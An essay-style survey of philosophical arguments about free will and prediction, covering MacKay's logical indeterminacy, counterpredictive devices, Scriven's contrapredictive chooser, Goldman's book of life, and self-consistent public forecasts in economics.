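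MacKay later defined a free decision more fully in *The Clockwork Image* (1974), and Coghill takes this definition as the standard one. On this definition, a decision is free if its outcome is up to the agent, meaning that nobody will make the decision unless he does and that he is in a position to make it. There must also be no full description of the outcome, known or unknown to him, that he would be right to regard as inevitable and would be "unable to falsify".

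### Does Katie lack a piece of knowledge?

MacKay disputed the stock argument that Katie feels free because she does not know the true state of affairs. He denied that she lacks any knowledge she could have. Missing information would make an ignorant person better informed, but if Katie received the scientist's forecast and believed it, her belief would have no sound basis. MacKay wrote in the 1960 paper, which Norman quotes, that "no evidence-for-us at that point exists", and that choosing is something "to be done".

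MacKay called this logical relativity, by analogy with Einstein. The scientist is right to believe that Katie will have porridge, and Katie is right to believe that she has a decision to make and that it won't be made unless she makes it. After breakfast she can agree that the scientist was right. Norman points out that this differs from relativism, because a third person could correctly say what each of them ought to believe.

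MacKay went further and denied that the scientist's description is true. He held that a truth is something anyone would be right to believe. Katie would be wrong to believe the description, so it is only "valid" for the scientist. The philosopher C. J. F. Williams objected in 1960 that the same reasoning would deny the truth of statements that are clearly true. Katie cannot consistently believe the statement "Katie is mistaken in thinking that there is milk in the fridge", but the statement is true if she thinks there is milk in the fridge and the fridge is empty. MacKay replied that Katie has made a mistake in Williams's example, which she can correct by changing her mind, while nobody has made a mistake in MacKay's own example.

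That difference is real, but it does not affect the truth of either statement. "Katie is fast asleep" may be true at midnight even though Katie cannot rightly believe it then, and she makes no mistake by sleeping. There are truths about a person that she cannot correctly believe at the time. MacKay found an interesting group of these truths, but he did not show that they are true only for some people.

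The longest debate about the argument took place in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans opened it in 1970 with "Free Will in a Mechanistic Universe?" and returned to it in 1972. Other critics thought MacKay was saying that future brain states have no causes, or that freedom depends on the speed of computation, and Larry DeWitt accused him of contradicting himself. Coghill considers these misunderstandings, which MacKay cleared up in replies of 1971 and 1973. The claim about causes is clearly a misreading, since MacKay assumed determinism throughout. In the 1973 reply he reduced his thesis to the claim that no complete specification of a person's brain state exists that she would be correct to believe and incorrect to disbelieve.

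J. W. N. Watkins made a more constructive proposal in 1971. He agreed with MacKay about free choice but disliked the idea that a statement could be true for one person and not for another, so he included the conditions in the forecast, as in "If nobody tells Katie about this forecast, and nothing else interferes, she will have porridge." Katie can believe this as readily as the scientist can, so the same statement is true for both of them.

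In his 1971 reply, parts of which Norman quotes, MacKay objected that the conditional statement is weaker than what the scientist knows, because the scientist is entitled to believe outright that Katie will have porridge. MacKay wrote that however many conditions the scientist adds, the truth value of the original forecast remains indeterminate for the agent until the agent makes up his mind. But MacKay also conceded that the agent has no reason to deny that the distant observers have a correct prediction, and would be deluding himself if he thought he could falsify their secret expectations. Coghill thinks MacKay did not recognise this as a concession.

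The concession makes it hard to deny that Katie is ignorant. She can know that a correct forecast is lying in the scientist's drawer without knowing whether the word on it is "porridge" or "prunes". Her ignorance is unusual because nobody can remove it before she chooses without perhaps changing her choice, but the scientist still knows a fact that she doesn't. J. McDermott, another critic in the journal, had read MacKay as claiming that people are free because they do not yet know what they will do. Norman replies that Katie doesn't know because no true prediction exists for her to know. That reply no longer works once MacKay has accepted that the observers' prediction is correct.

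Fink agrees with Watkins that logical indeterminacy does not exist. He thinks the decider is still ignorant of how she will decide, and that this ignorance is essential to a free choice because nobody can weigh alternatives while thinking of the answer. To explain how someone could deliberate after receiving a correct forecast, he argues that people do not constantly think of everything they know. Katie might read the forecast, stop deliberating, think about something else and then go back to comparing porridge with prunes. Fink admits that this may seem "a little schizophrenic". This explanation may also be unnecessary, since the Katie who knew from ten years of habit that she would have coffee could still weigh the reasons for tea.

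### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

The scientist might try to calculate in advance how Katie will react to the forecast. MacKay first argued that this would lead to an endless regress, because the scientist would have to allow for the effects of allowing for the effects, and so on. But a predictor can look directly for a self-consistent forecast, as Fink objected to Popper's version of this regress. Katie has only two breakfasts to choose from, so the scientist can work out what she would do after hearing each forecast.

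Suppose she is suggestible and always has what she hears she will have. Then both "porridge" and "prunes" are self-consistent forecasts. If she is contrary and always does the opposite, neither is. If she can't stand prunes and will have porridge whatever anyone tells her, only "porridge" is. None of these calculations involves a regress. (Mathematicians have theorems about when a self-consistent forecast must exist.)

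William Hasker, who debated MacKay in 1978, proposed a method of successive corrections. The scientist predicts what Katie would do if she heard nothing, then what she would do after hearing that prediction, and so on, until another round makes no significant difference. The method succeeds at once with the suggestible Katie, but with the contrary Katie it alternates between porridge and prunes forever. Norman suggests that MacKay would have appealed to random noise in the brain, which might turn a negligible difference into a large one. But the thought experiment assumes a deterministic brain, so a defender of the argument can't rely on randomness.

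Major C. W. Hume, a listener at one of MacKay's talks, suggested a trick for dealing with contrary people. The scientist works out that Katie will choose prunes if she hears "porridge", so he tells her "porridge" and privately expects prunes. MacKay answered that the scientist is then not telling her what he believes. If he did, his prediction would fail. MacKay is right, and his answer shows that being able to control Katie's choice is different from being able to tell her what it will be.

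MacKay's main reply concerned the suggestible Katie. He accepted that the scientist might be able to give her an adjusted forecast, one that already allows for her believing it. She would be right to believe this forecast, but she would not be wrong to disbelieve it, because its accuracy depends on her believing it. It therefore fails the second half of the test for a claim to assent. John Thorp later objected that in most of MacKay's own examples a person could believe an adjusted forecast without falsifying it. *Grice's "Indeterminacy"* (JLS, 2011), a blog post that largely reproduces an article by C. Tinker, defends MacKay on the grounds that he never denied that Katie could believe such a forecast, only that she had to.

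The ordinary and adjusted cases together give a short proof of MacKay's thesis about brain states. A complete description of Katie's present beliefs must include whether she believes that description. If it includes that she does not, she would be wrong to believe it. If it includes that she does, she would not be wrong to disbelieve it. So no complete description of her beliefs can have an unconditional claim to her assent, however clever the scientist is.

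Hasker's strongest objection concerned a forecast that Katie is certain to believe. In a deterministic world the scientist may have calculated both that she will have porridge if she believes the forecast and that she will believe it. It would still be logically possible for her to disbelieve it, but Hasker said it is also logically possible for her to turn into a toad. MacKay replied that Hasker had confused rational obligation with psychological capacity. The question was whether Katie would be making a mistake if she rejected the forecast, not whether she could reject it.

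Coghill constructs a similar case and considers it a strong counterexample because what a person would be correct to believe differs from what she is able to believe. MacKay's definition of a free decision includes the phrase "unable to falsify", and a person who is bound to believe the forecast seems unable to falsify it.

MacKay's reply works as an account of what Katie ought to believe. If she is suggestible, the scientist could have given her either forecast, and she would have made it true. The facts about her brain before he spoke did not favour porridge over prunes, so they gave her no reason to accept one forecast and reject the other.

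The reply is less convincing as an account of freedom. Suppose someone has rewired Katie's brain so that she believes whatever a certain voice tells her and acts on it. The voice tells her that she will have porridge, and she does. This forecast, too, would have been false if she had disbelieved it, so it has no unconditional claim to her assent. Yet few people would call her choice free. MacKay could answer that the rewired Katie is not in a position to make the decision, which is another part of his definition. But then that condition separates free decisions from unfree ones, and the argument about forecasts does not help.

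Hasker concluded that MacKay's criterion was empty. If no description of a believer's state could have the required claim to her assent, then saying that none exists is a tautology, from which only tautologies follow. JLS replies that the statement might be a necessary truth without being a tautology. That may be so, but we still can't use a condition that every thinking creature meets at every moment to identify which of its decisions are free. The criterion is not empty in this way when applied to particular actions, since it separates choosing porridge from sneezing.

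The argument may also have little to do with persons. In the 1950s the philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum described a computer that predicts that a guided missile will miss its target. The computer sends this prediction to the missile as new instructions, and the missile changes course and hits the target. Sending the prediction makes it false, although everything involved obeys ordinary physical laws, and nobody thinks the missile is free. Hume had asked MacKay whether a computer program could reproduce his situation. MacKay said that it could reproduce the logical pattern, but that a computer handles only the symbols of beliefs, so the question of what is true for the computer does not arise. If this is right, the physical disturbance is not enough for freedom, and MacKay's case depends on Katie being a believer with reasons.

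### Coghill's charge of a modal fallacy

Coghill accepts what MacKay says about brain states but thinks that he makes a mistake when he goes on to talk about what is inevitable. Let B be the statement that Katie's brain is in the state that the scientist found, and let A be the statement that she has porridge. Determinism, with the laws held fixed, gives

□(B → A),

which means that in every possible world where B is true, A is true too. It does not give

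B → □A,

which means that if B is true in one world, Katie has porridge in every world. Confusing the two is the modal fallacy. According to Coghill, MacKay treats Katie's porridge as inevitable for the scientist, which would require the second formula. The first formula has a claim to everyone's assent, including Katie's, since she can agree that a person in that state would have porridge without believing that she is in it.

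MacKay's 1970 footnote suggests an answer. By "unconditional assent" he meant assent that a person is committed to once she accepts the theory and the data, and he added that the premises themselves had no such claim to assent. The scientist accepts B because he has observed it, accepts □(B → A) because of the laws, and infers A without needing □A. Coghill finds this use of "unconditional" odd, and it is, but on this reading MacKay has not committed the fallacy.

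To repair the argument, Coghill compares two possible worlds. In one, only the scientist knows about Katie's brain state. B is true there, and since nobody can change what has already happened, Coghill treats it as necessary from then on. It follows that A is necessary too. In the other world the scientist tells Katie, which changes her brain, so B is false. Nothing about A follows from □(B → A) and "not B". Coghill concludes that in this world both A and "not A" are possible,

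◇A & ◇¬A,

and that Katie's future is therefore open.

This conclusion does not follow. One premise no longer gives information about Katie's breakfast, but something else may still fix it. After the scientist has told her, her brain is in another state, B′, and in a deterministic world B′ and her surroundings determine whether she has porridge or prunes. By Coghill's reasoning about the first world, that breakfast would be just as necessary as the other one. An outside predictor could calculate it. Telling Katie may change which future she has, but it does not give her more than one future compatible with the past and the laws, so any openness MacKay found is not nomic.

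### From brain states to breakfast

Even without the modal logic, there is a problem between steps 5 and 6. A change in Katie's brain state removes the scientist's original reason for predicting porridge, but it does not make the prediction false. Williams came close to this point when he distinguished a prediction's being logically impossible to believe from its data including the agent's ignorance of it. He imagined an astrologer whose reliable method did not depend on the agent's brain state. Katie could believe that astrologer's prediction without undermining the evidence for it.

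The scientist can do this without astrology by calculating more than once. Suppose he works out what Katie will do after hearing the forecast, both if she believes it and if she does not. If she dislikes prunes enough, she will have porridge in both cases. Then she would be right to believe the forecast and wrong to disbelieve it. The table compares this forecast with the others.

| What the scientist gives Katie | Accurate if she believes it? | Accurate if she does not? | Unconditional claim to her assent? |
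|---|---|---|---|
| The date of an eclipse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A complete description of her beliefs that omits her belief in it | No | Yes | No |
| A complete description of her beliefs that includes her belief in it | Yes | No | No |
| "You will have porridge", when she would have it either way | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Given MacKay's assumption about beliefs and brains, the first five steps of his argument hold, but the sixth does not follow in general. The complete description has no unconditional claim to Katie's assent, but a forecast of a single action can have one, because it leaves out almost everything about her brain, including what she believes about the forecast.

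MacKay might reply that a Katie who would have porridge either way has already made up her mind, so there is no choice left to predict. This seems right in some cases, but she may not have thought about breakfast yet, and when she does, her reasons may lead her to porridge in the normal way. JLS reports that MacKay made an exception for outcomes whose causes no longer depend on the part of the brain that stores the agent's beliefs. Katie's porridge is not such an outcome, because it depends on her belief that prunes are horrible, though not on what she believes about the forecast. MacKay called it an "empirical fact" that any attempt to tell an agent what he will voluntarily do only gives him a fresh opportunity to choose. If Lloyd's wife had told him at Josie's that he was about to order the chile rellenos, he would have had a fresh opportunity to choose, and he would probably still have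 ordered them.

The argument also does not help settle the main dispute about determinism. Hasker held that a free action must have no sufficient cause before it, and nothing in MacKay's six steps removes such causes. C. Stephen Evans suggested that MacKay could be read as an ordinary compatibilist, for whom Katie is free because she would have acted differently if her beliefs or desires had been different. Coghill rejects this reading because MacKay also denied that any outcome is inevitable for the agent. But since the sixth step fails, something like Evans's reading may be the most defensible part of MacKay's position. It applies whether Katie can't stand prunes or might change her mind.

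The sixth step holds for some agents. If Katie would respond to every possible forecast of her breakfast by making it false, then no forecast revealed to her can be correct. Whether an agent responds this way depends on how she is built or what she has decided to do, and MacKay's premises about brains and beliefs do not settle it.

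## A device that does the opposite of what it is told it will do

Katie may or may not respond to a forecast of her breakfast by making it false, but anyone with a battery and some wire can build a counterpredictive device, a mechanism that always does the opposite of any prediction it receives about itself. One example is a box with a red light and a green light on top, and a red button and a green button in front. Anyone who wants to predict which light will be on at noon must press the button of that colour at 11:59. The wires cross inside the box, so the green button turns on the red light and the red button turns on the green one.

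Nothing in the box is random. Written as a program, it takes four lines:

```
def box(prediction):
    if prediction == "green":
        return "red"
    return "green"
```

As Ismael points out, Newton's equations plainly allow someone to build such a box on a tabletop, so determinism is no obstacle to it.

Now suppose that Laplace's intelligence is part of the world and has to press one of the buttons. It knows the laws and the complete state of the world that morning, including the wiring of the box, and can calculate as fast as it likes. In a deterministic world these facts fix which light will be on at noon, so it seems the intelligence should be able to predict the light. But whichever button it presses, the other light comes on. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

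### A chooser who works out the prediction herself

The best-known early version of the paradox, in Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), concerns people rather than a device. Scriven started with the self-defeating forecasts that sociologists had studied, and noticed that a forecast can defeat itself even if nobody announces it. If an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record, the driver learns what the agent expects and may drive more carefully. A person may also work out what a silent predictor must have concluded.

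Suppose a predictor wants to infer Katie's breakfast from a body of information, I, which includes general laws as well as facts about her. Katie chooses rationally, she knows what is in I, and she can calculate what it implies about her choice before she has to make it. She is also what Scriven called a contrapredictive. Let ūᵢ be the value to her of breakfast i if the predictor has predicted it, and let u be the extra value of surprising the predictor. Then

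u > max ūᵢ − min ūᵢ,

so she would rather surprise the predictor with her least favourite breakfast than have her favourite as predicted.

Suppose that I implies, correctly, that Katie will have porridge. A rational predictor will then predict porridge if he accepts I. Katie has done the same calculation and knows this, so she has prunes, which contradicts the assumption. Scriven concluded that I must imply either a false prediction or none.

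He thought this was a stronger result than the familiar one about announcements. A psychologist can protect an ordinary prediction by not telling the subject, but here there is no correct prediction to hide. In his words, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." The argument is also supposed to work without randomness, so Katie doesn't need to toss a coin, which would only make her exactly as unpredictable as the coin. He added that the argument applies equally to computers, since a programmer can easily give one the contrapredictive motive.

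One objection was that the argument is circular. If someone knew everything about Katie, perhaps she would have to do what he predicted. Scriven answered with an experiment on himself. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an omniscient psychologist would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none matched is 1 in 1,024, and he has never found himself unable to turn the other way. He admitted that responding this way is "a fairly trivial feat", and the two-light box would pass the same test.

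A year later, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and his Harvard colleague Richardson found a hidden premise in the proof, that both parties, which they called the predictor and the avoider, can finish their calculations. The predictor must be able to finish, or its failure shows only that it needed a better computer, and the avoider must be able to finish to know which prediction to defy. But to work out what the other will do, each has to work out the other's calculations. Suppose, for illustration, that simulating a calculation always takes more steps than performing it. Then the predictor needs more steps than the avoider, and the avoider needs more than the predictor, which is impossible.

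Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that the predictor and the avoider could both finish their calculations. Without that premise, every predictor may still have some possible avoider that can escape it, and every avoider some possible predictor that can catch it. Scriven wanted a single avoider that escapes every possible predictor. Giving the avoider unlimited time does not help, because a predictor could have unlimited time too, and both would then calculate forever unless both can finish after all.

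The statistician I. J. Good also connected the puzzle with speed in a short 1971 paper. As Rummens and Cuypers reconstruct his view, the predictor makes a secret prediction, the avoider works it out and plans to defy it, the predictor allows for this plan, and so on, until the faster side makes the last move. Whether anyone can predict Katie's breakfast would then depend on who has the faster computer.

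The objection about time does not apply to the two-light box, because the box simulates nothing and so has no calculation to finish. The 11:59 deadline prevents a very fast predictor from waiting until the instant before noon, when the light could no longer change and the predictor would be reporting the result rather than predicting it.

Popper's 1950 argument needed a single task at which every possible predictor fails. The box also seems to supply one, except that Popper's tasks concerned isolated systems, and the box is not isolated if its light depends on which button the predictor presses.

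### The equation P = not-P

Rummens and Cuypers reduced the puzzle to an equation. Let P be the prediction and A the action, with 0 for red and 1 for green. The predictor has to make P equal to A, while the wiring makes A equal to not-P. It therefore needs a value for which

P = not-P,

and neither 0 nor 1 will do. Learning more about the box does not help, because the equation stays the same.

Even so, what happens at noon is fully determined. Suppose the embedded predictor is programmed to press red if it can't find a solution. It presses red at 11:59, and the green light comes on at noon. An outside predictor can foresee both events, and so can the embedded predictor, by working through its own program. But pressing green still wouldn't give a correct prediction, because the red light would then come on.

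The box therefore does not make anything unknowable. If the predictor writes "green" in a notebook unconnected to the box, the note will be correct. The predictor fails only when it must both work out which light will come on and press the matching button. A more intrusive device might respond to the predictor's memory instead of to button presses, and light up red whenever the predictor had concluded "green". The predictor then could not reach the correct conclusion even in private, at least in any part of its memory that the device reads.

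Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference between the two kinds of predictor by counting equations. As before, S(t₀) is the complete state of the world at the start. Let g and h be the functions by which this state and the laws fix the embedded predictor's output P and the action A, and let P* be the outside predictor's answer. For the outside predictor,

P = g(S(t₀))
A = h(S(t₀))
P* = A.

These are three equations for three unknowns, and they always have a solution, since P* is not an event in the world and can take whatever value A has. For the embedded predictor,

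P = g(S(t₀))
A = h(S(t₀))
P = A.

Now there are three equations but only two unknowns. The laws and the starting state already fix P and A, so requiring them to be equal is an extra constraint, and determinism does not guarantee that the world satisfies it.

The equations also apply when nobody announces a prediction. Katie's choice and the silent predictor's conclusion have a common cause in the earlier state of the world, and she works out the conclusion from what she knows of that state, then defies it. She could not defy an outside predictor in this way, because its answer P* equals A by definition, so defying it would require A = not-A.

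According to Rummens and Cuypers, Scriven confused what information implies with what someone inside the world can deduce from it. In a deterministic world, complete information about the morning, together with the laws, implies what Katie will have. Scriven's conditions rule out only a predictor who deduces it in time, because her choice depends on that deduction.

The extra constraint is not always hard to satisfy. A "fatalist" device behaves like the suggestible Katie and makes every prediction true. Rummens and Cuypers treat this as an exception and expect that there will generally be no solution when an action depends on a prediction of it. But a device with n lights can respond to the n possible predictions in nⁿ ways, and (n − 1)ⁿ of these make every prediction false. That is one way in four with two lights, and the share stays below 37% however many lights there are. So in most cases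 at least one prediction is self-consistent, contrary to what Rummens and Cuypers expect.

How often real systems behave like the box is an empirical question. The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an exact forecast that remains true after the voters have read it. Scriven replied that there may be no such forecast if the voters' response jumps at 50%. For example, the pollster could not publish a correct figure if a candidate would get 55% of the vote after any forecast that she will lose, but only 45% after any forecast that she will win, because some of her supporters would then decide that she doesn't need them.

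### Can a device defy an outside predictor?

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers rejects the contrast between the two kinds of predictor. Takács sets out Gijsbers's argument in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*. An outside predictor must use some procedure to derive its answer from the initial state. If the world contains a computer that can run the same procedure, a device in that world can use it to find out the prediction and then do the opposite. This works even if the predictor is outside the world and nobody reveals the prediction. Gijsbers concludes that the unpredictability follows from Turing's proof about the halting problem, not from the fact that predictions are physical events.

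Rummens replied in 2024. According to Takács, Rummens considers the argument from Turing an artificial, formal construction that is irrelevant to physical agents such as people. He takes a prediction to be an event in space and time, in which a predictor computes a result and stores it in its memory or brain.

Who is right depends on whether the prediction has a deadline. Suppose the world runs in discrete steps that a computer can calculate, and noon is a million steps away. An outside predictor can take as long as it likes to calculate them all. A device inside the world that is built to defy the answer would need it before noon. As in Lloyd's proof about deadlines, the device can't get it in time, so it is the avoider, of the two sides Lewis and Richardson described, that fails to finish. The device shows some light by default, and the outside predictor's calculation includes this.

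Gijsbers has a point when the prediction has no deadline. If devices in the world have unlimited time and memory, no procedure can correctly determine for every device whether its green light will ever come on, whether the procedure is run inside or outside the world. This limits outside predictors that have to calculate, but it does not stop them from predicting which light will be on at noon. It also does not affect determinism, since it is still settled whether the green light ever comes on.

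### Is there anything to explain?

Ismael compares the box to a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather. That story is consistent only if something always stops him, such as slipping on a banana peel. It would be odd if such an accident had to happen whenever a perfect predictor met a counterpredictive device in a deterministic world without time travel. Ismael concludes that no natural oracle is possible, because no part of the world can have information about the world's total state.

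Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that solving the puzzle doesn't require ruling out oracles. They consider someone who says that he correctly predicts you will have eggs tomorrow, and that hearing this will make you choose not to. His statement is incoherent, although it mentions neither an oracle nor determinism. The puzzle would also arise for a being that received its information directly from the future instead of calculating it. It is therefore impossible in any world for a correct prediction to reach a working box and make itself false.

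In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst accepts that the situation is logically impossible but would still like an explanation, just as mathematicians who have proved a theorem sometimes look for another proof that shows why it is true. He also asks readers to imagine being the intelligence. If a box will operate tomorrow, it seems that they cannot know the initial conditions and the laws today and correctly calculate what follows. The puzzle is how something that hasn't happened yet could prevent them from doing so.

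The ordinary box doesn't prevent prediction, since the predictor that presses red by default can know today that the green light will come on. The question is harder for a device that responds to the predictor's actual conclusion, but Syrakos (2024) gives an answer in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* by following the calculation step by step.

His example is a computer in a sealed room with a row of dominoes. It has to predict whether the last domino will fall, and indicate its prediction by placing a heavy block in one of two slots. The slot that means "it will fall" is just behind the domino, where the block holds it up. The slot that means "it will stand" is further away, where the block lets it fall. The computer simulates everything in the room, including itself, until it reaches the moment when it will move the block. It can't continue, because where the block goes depends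 on a prediction it hasn't made yet. If it assumes that the domino will fall, it calculates that the domino will stand, and if it assumes that the domino will stand, it calculates that the domino will fall.

The intelligence fails because its calculation requires its own result as an input, and no possible result is consistent with the device's wiring. Both the wiring and the design of the predictor belong to the present state of the world, so the failure doesn't involve any influence from the future.

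Syrakos argues that the paradox disappears once we describe the task in physical terms. The computer has to place the block so that the domino falls if the block supports it and stands if the block does not. Nobody would be surprised that this is impossible. It is like asking someone to predict whether a square on a sheet of paper will be filled or empty, when she must fill it in to answer "empty" and leave it blank to answer "filled". The computer's task is impossible precisely because the laws of physics leave no room for exceptions.

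In a review of this paper, Dzhafarov (2023) objected that more was at stake. He compared the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") with a demon that tries to predict whether it will move in an hour and can contravene any prediction it makes. There is no further fact about whether the liar sentence is "really" true, but in an hour the demon will either move or stay where it is. This seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Syrakos says. The box still obeys deterministic laws, but it shows that a fact can be settled in advance even though no embedded predictor can give a correct answer about it in the required way.

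### Does determinism contradict itself?

Takács draws a much stronger conclusion, that "scientific determinism" is self-contradictory. In her example, a superintelligent predictor called SIP9000 faces a two-light box with a circuit called the Negator. Suppose that for every event Eₙ the predictor makes a correct prediction Pₙ, so that Pₙ = Eₙ. The Negator guarantees at least one event for which Pₙ ≠ Eₙ, which contradicts the assumption.

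The derivation is valid, but its conclusion depends on how determinism is defined. Like Popper, Takács defines "scientific determinism" in terms of predictability, but she holds that determinism itself should be defined this way.

- D: the world is deterministic in the usual sense.
- E: some embedded predictor can correctly predict every later event, even when it has to reveal the prediction.
- N: a working counterpredictive device receives the predictor's answer.

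E and N contradict each other, so at least one is false, but D contradicts neither. The box is a deterministic machine, and in the example with the default prediction, D and N are both true. To refute D, Takács would need the premise that D implies E, and the box is the standard counterexample to that premise. E is not self-contradictory, since the contradiction arises only when N is added. The argument therefore does not refute determinism in the sense physicists and most philosophers give the word.

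Takács also argues that Rummens and Cuypers overlooked the most basic case, in which the predictor and the agent are the same. In her example, Peter's computer calculates his next decision from the state of his brain. She says he can never know the decision in advance this way, because reading the answer changes that state. Her argument has the same gap as MacKay's, since Peter might order paella whether or not he had read "paella" on the screen.

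Syrakos has a better argument against complete self-prediction, which does not involve defiance. Suppose a computer predicts its own complete state at twice the speed of real time, so that after t seconds its memory represents its state at 2t. Its state at 2t represents its state at 4t, which represents its state at 8t, and so on, so its memory at time t would have to contain its entire future. This is a serious obstacle for a machine whose states never settle into a pattern, but it does not prevent a machine from predicting a single action, as the program that always ends by returning "tea" shows.

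### Defiance and freedom

Rummens and Cuypers think that earlier writers, including MacKay, were wrong to tie freedom directly to unpredictability. Unpredictability is not enough to make an agent free, since a soulless machine with crossed wires can defeat any prediction revealed to it. It isn't necessary either. If someone predicts that a man will help his neighbour repair a shed tomorrow, and the man sees no good reason not to, he does not lose his freedom just because the prediction fits his character and his reasons.

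Takács disagrees about the second point. She finds it intuitive that no predictor could calculate a free act in advance. The example of the shed is a good reason to doubt this intuition. She does accept that the paradox does little to explain what free will is.

Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over revealed predictions. The box rejects every prediction and the fatalist device accepts every one, but a person may accept or reject a prediction depending on what else she learns. Suppose someone tells Katie that she will have coffee. She might normally go along with this, but have tea if she discovers that the forecast comes from a coffee company trying to manipulate her. She might also have tea if she learns the forecast rests on a biological or social mechanism behind her liking for coffee, and decides she no longer wants to act on that liking. Her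 responses can be entirely deterministic. Rummens and Cuypers conjecture that this control is essential to free agency, at least in the compatibilist sense that does not require more than one possible future, but they leave the argument for another occasion.

Syrakos, who hopes that libertarianism is true, considers all of this irrelevant to free will. For him the question is whether factors beyond our control ultimately determine what we want and do, and in a deterministic world they do, whether or not anyone can predict the result. This is a correct objection to using the box against the consequence argument, because the box does not change the past or the laws, or give anyone a choice about either.

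The conjecture is more plausible as an account of deliberative openness, though the predictions contribute less to it than the name suggests. Unlike the box, Katie can respond to reasons, and a forecast is only one of the things that may give her a reason. Being able to reject forecasts also does not always protect her from manipulation. If she rejects every forecast she knows is from the coffee company, the company can use Major Hume's trick and predict tea to get her to drink coffee.

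## A book that correctly tells its reader's future

*Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life* (1968), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, describes a man who reads a detailed account of his own future, tries to prove it wrong, and fails. This is the opposite of what happens with a contrary machine, which falsifies every prediction it receives.

### Goldman's afternoon in the library

Goldman tells the story in the first person, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012). He finds a dusty volume in a library with his own name as its title. Its account of his childhood matches his memory and reminds him of events he had forgotten. He turns to that day's date and finds entries that describe him taking the book off the shelf at 2:36 p.m. and reading it at 3:03, the time now on the clock, so the book covers its own effects on him.

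He decides to prove the book wrong. The entry for eighteen minutes later is "He is reading this sentence", so he only has to avoid reading that sentence at that time. He closes the book. But it has revived an old memory, so he goes back to the passage about it, which seems safe, and loses track of time. When he notices the time, it is 3:21. He thinks the entry was for 3:19 and that he has already proved the book wrong. He looks up the entry to make sure and reads the sentence, which turns out to be the entry for 3:21.

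Nothing in the story overrides his intentions. He closes the book because he wants to refute it, rereads the old passage because he enjoys it, and looks up the entry because he wants to check the time. The entry comes true because of these ordinary actions. Goldman concluded that a deterministic world containing accurate predictions of people's actions could look very much like ours, so ours may be deterministic too, though he did not claim to have shown that it is. The story seems coherent, and if it is, a person could read a true prediction of his own voluntary action.

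### How lucky the book has to be

The story depends on two accidents, the daydream and the mistake about the time. If Goldman had handed the book to a librarian and gone home, the entry would have been false. Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011) describes a hypothetical perverse reader, Fred Schmidlap, who defies whatever he reads about himself, so no book of life that he reads can be correct. Readers who are not perverse could read their own books without making them false.

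Rummens and Cuypers accept that a book like Goldman's could exist in some deterministic world. But they dismiss it as a quirky exception, because each entry the reader sees in advance must meet the extra constraint they found for embedded predictors.

Suppose a book covers k choices between two options, the reader sees each entry before he chooses, and each choice depends only on its own entry. As with the two-light device, only one of his four possible ways of responding rules out a correct entry. If all four were equally common, the chance that some text would be right about every choice would be (3/4)ᵏ, or about 6% for ten choices and 0.3% for twenty.

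But real readers do not respond at random. A reader who acts for good reasons, and doesn't care whether a book predicted his actions, meets the condition at every entry without luck. Luck is necessary only if the reader wants to prove the book wrong, and more of it is necessary if he is good at doing so.

### Forecasts that stay true after publication

Economists had already studied the same problem for whole populations. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper from the same year, responded to this kind of pessimism by studying when a public prediction still comes true even though it can influence events. Grunberg and Modigliani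 considered prices, and Simon considered elections.

Suppose that a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast or if the forecast were 50%. For every point above 50 that a pollster forecasts, a quarter of a point's worth of her supporters stay at home, and for every point below 50 the same number of extra supporters turn out. If the pollster publishes x%, her result is

R(x) = 60 − ¼(x − 50).

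The forecast of 60% is correct only if it stays private. If the pollster publishes it, the candidate gets 57.5%. But the equation R(x) = x has the solution x = 58. If the pollster publishes 58%, enough supporters stay at home to lower her share from 60% to 58%.

The general proof assumes only that R is continuous, so that it never jumps as the forecast changes, and that forecasts and results both lie between 0 and 100. The difference R(x) − x cannot be negative at x = 0, because no result is below 0, and it cannot be positive at x = 100, because no result is above 100. Since the difference is also continuous, it must be zero for some x from 0 to 100, and there the forecast equals the result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present this as a puzzle in which you draw a square and its rising diagonal, then try to get from the left side to the right side without leaving the square, lifting the pencil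 or touching the diagonal. A theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer extends the proof to forecasts of several numbers at once, such as the vote shares of five parties.

The theorem guarantees that a self-consistent forecast exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. If the pollster corrects her forecast repeatedly, as Hasker proposed for Katie's breakfast, she gets 60, 57.5, 58.1 and then 57.97, and the forecasts soon settle at 58. If the voters reacted six times as strongly, the same method would give 60, 45, 67.5 and 33.75, and the swings would keep growing, even though a forecast of 54% would still be self-consistent.

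The pollster must also know how voters will respond, including how many will believe her. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that each level of belief has its own correct public forecast, so one may exist that no forecaster ever finds. If voters reacted only half as strongly as the pollster assumed, her forecast of 58% would produce a result of 59%, and the correct forecast would have been about 58.9%. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

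### Responses that jump

The proof does not apply to a contrary reader who chooses between coffee and tea and always picks the one the book doesn't predict. If coffee is 0 and tea is 1, a line drawn between the reader's two responses would cross the diagonal, where prediction and choice match, at ½. But there is no option halfway between coffee and tea, so a correct prediction P would have to satisfy P = not-P, which has no solution.

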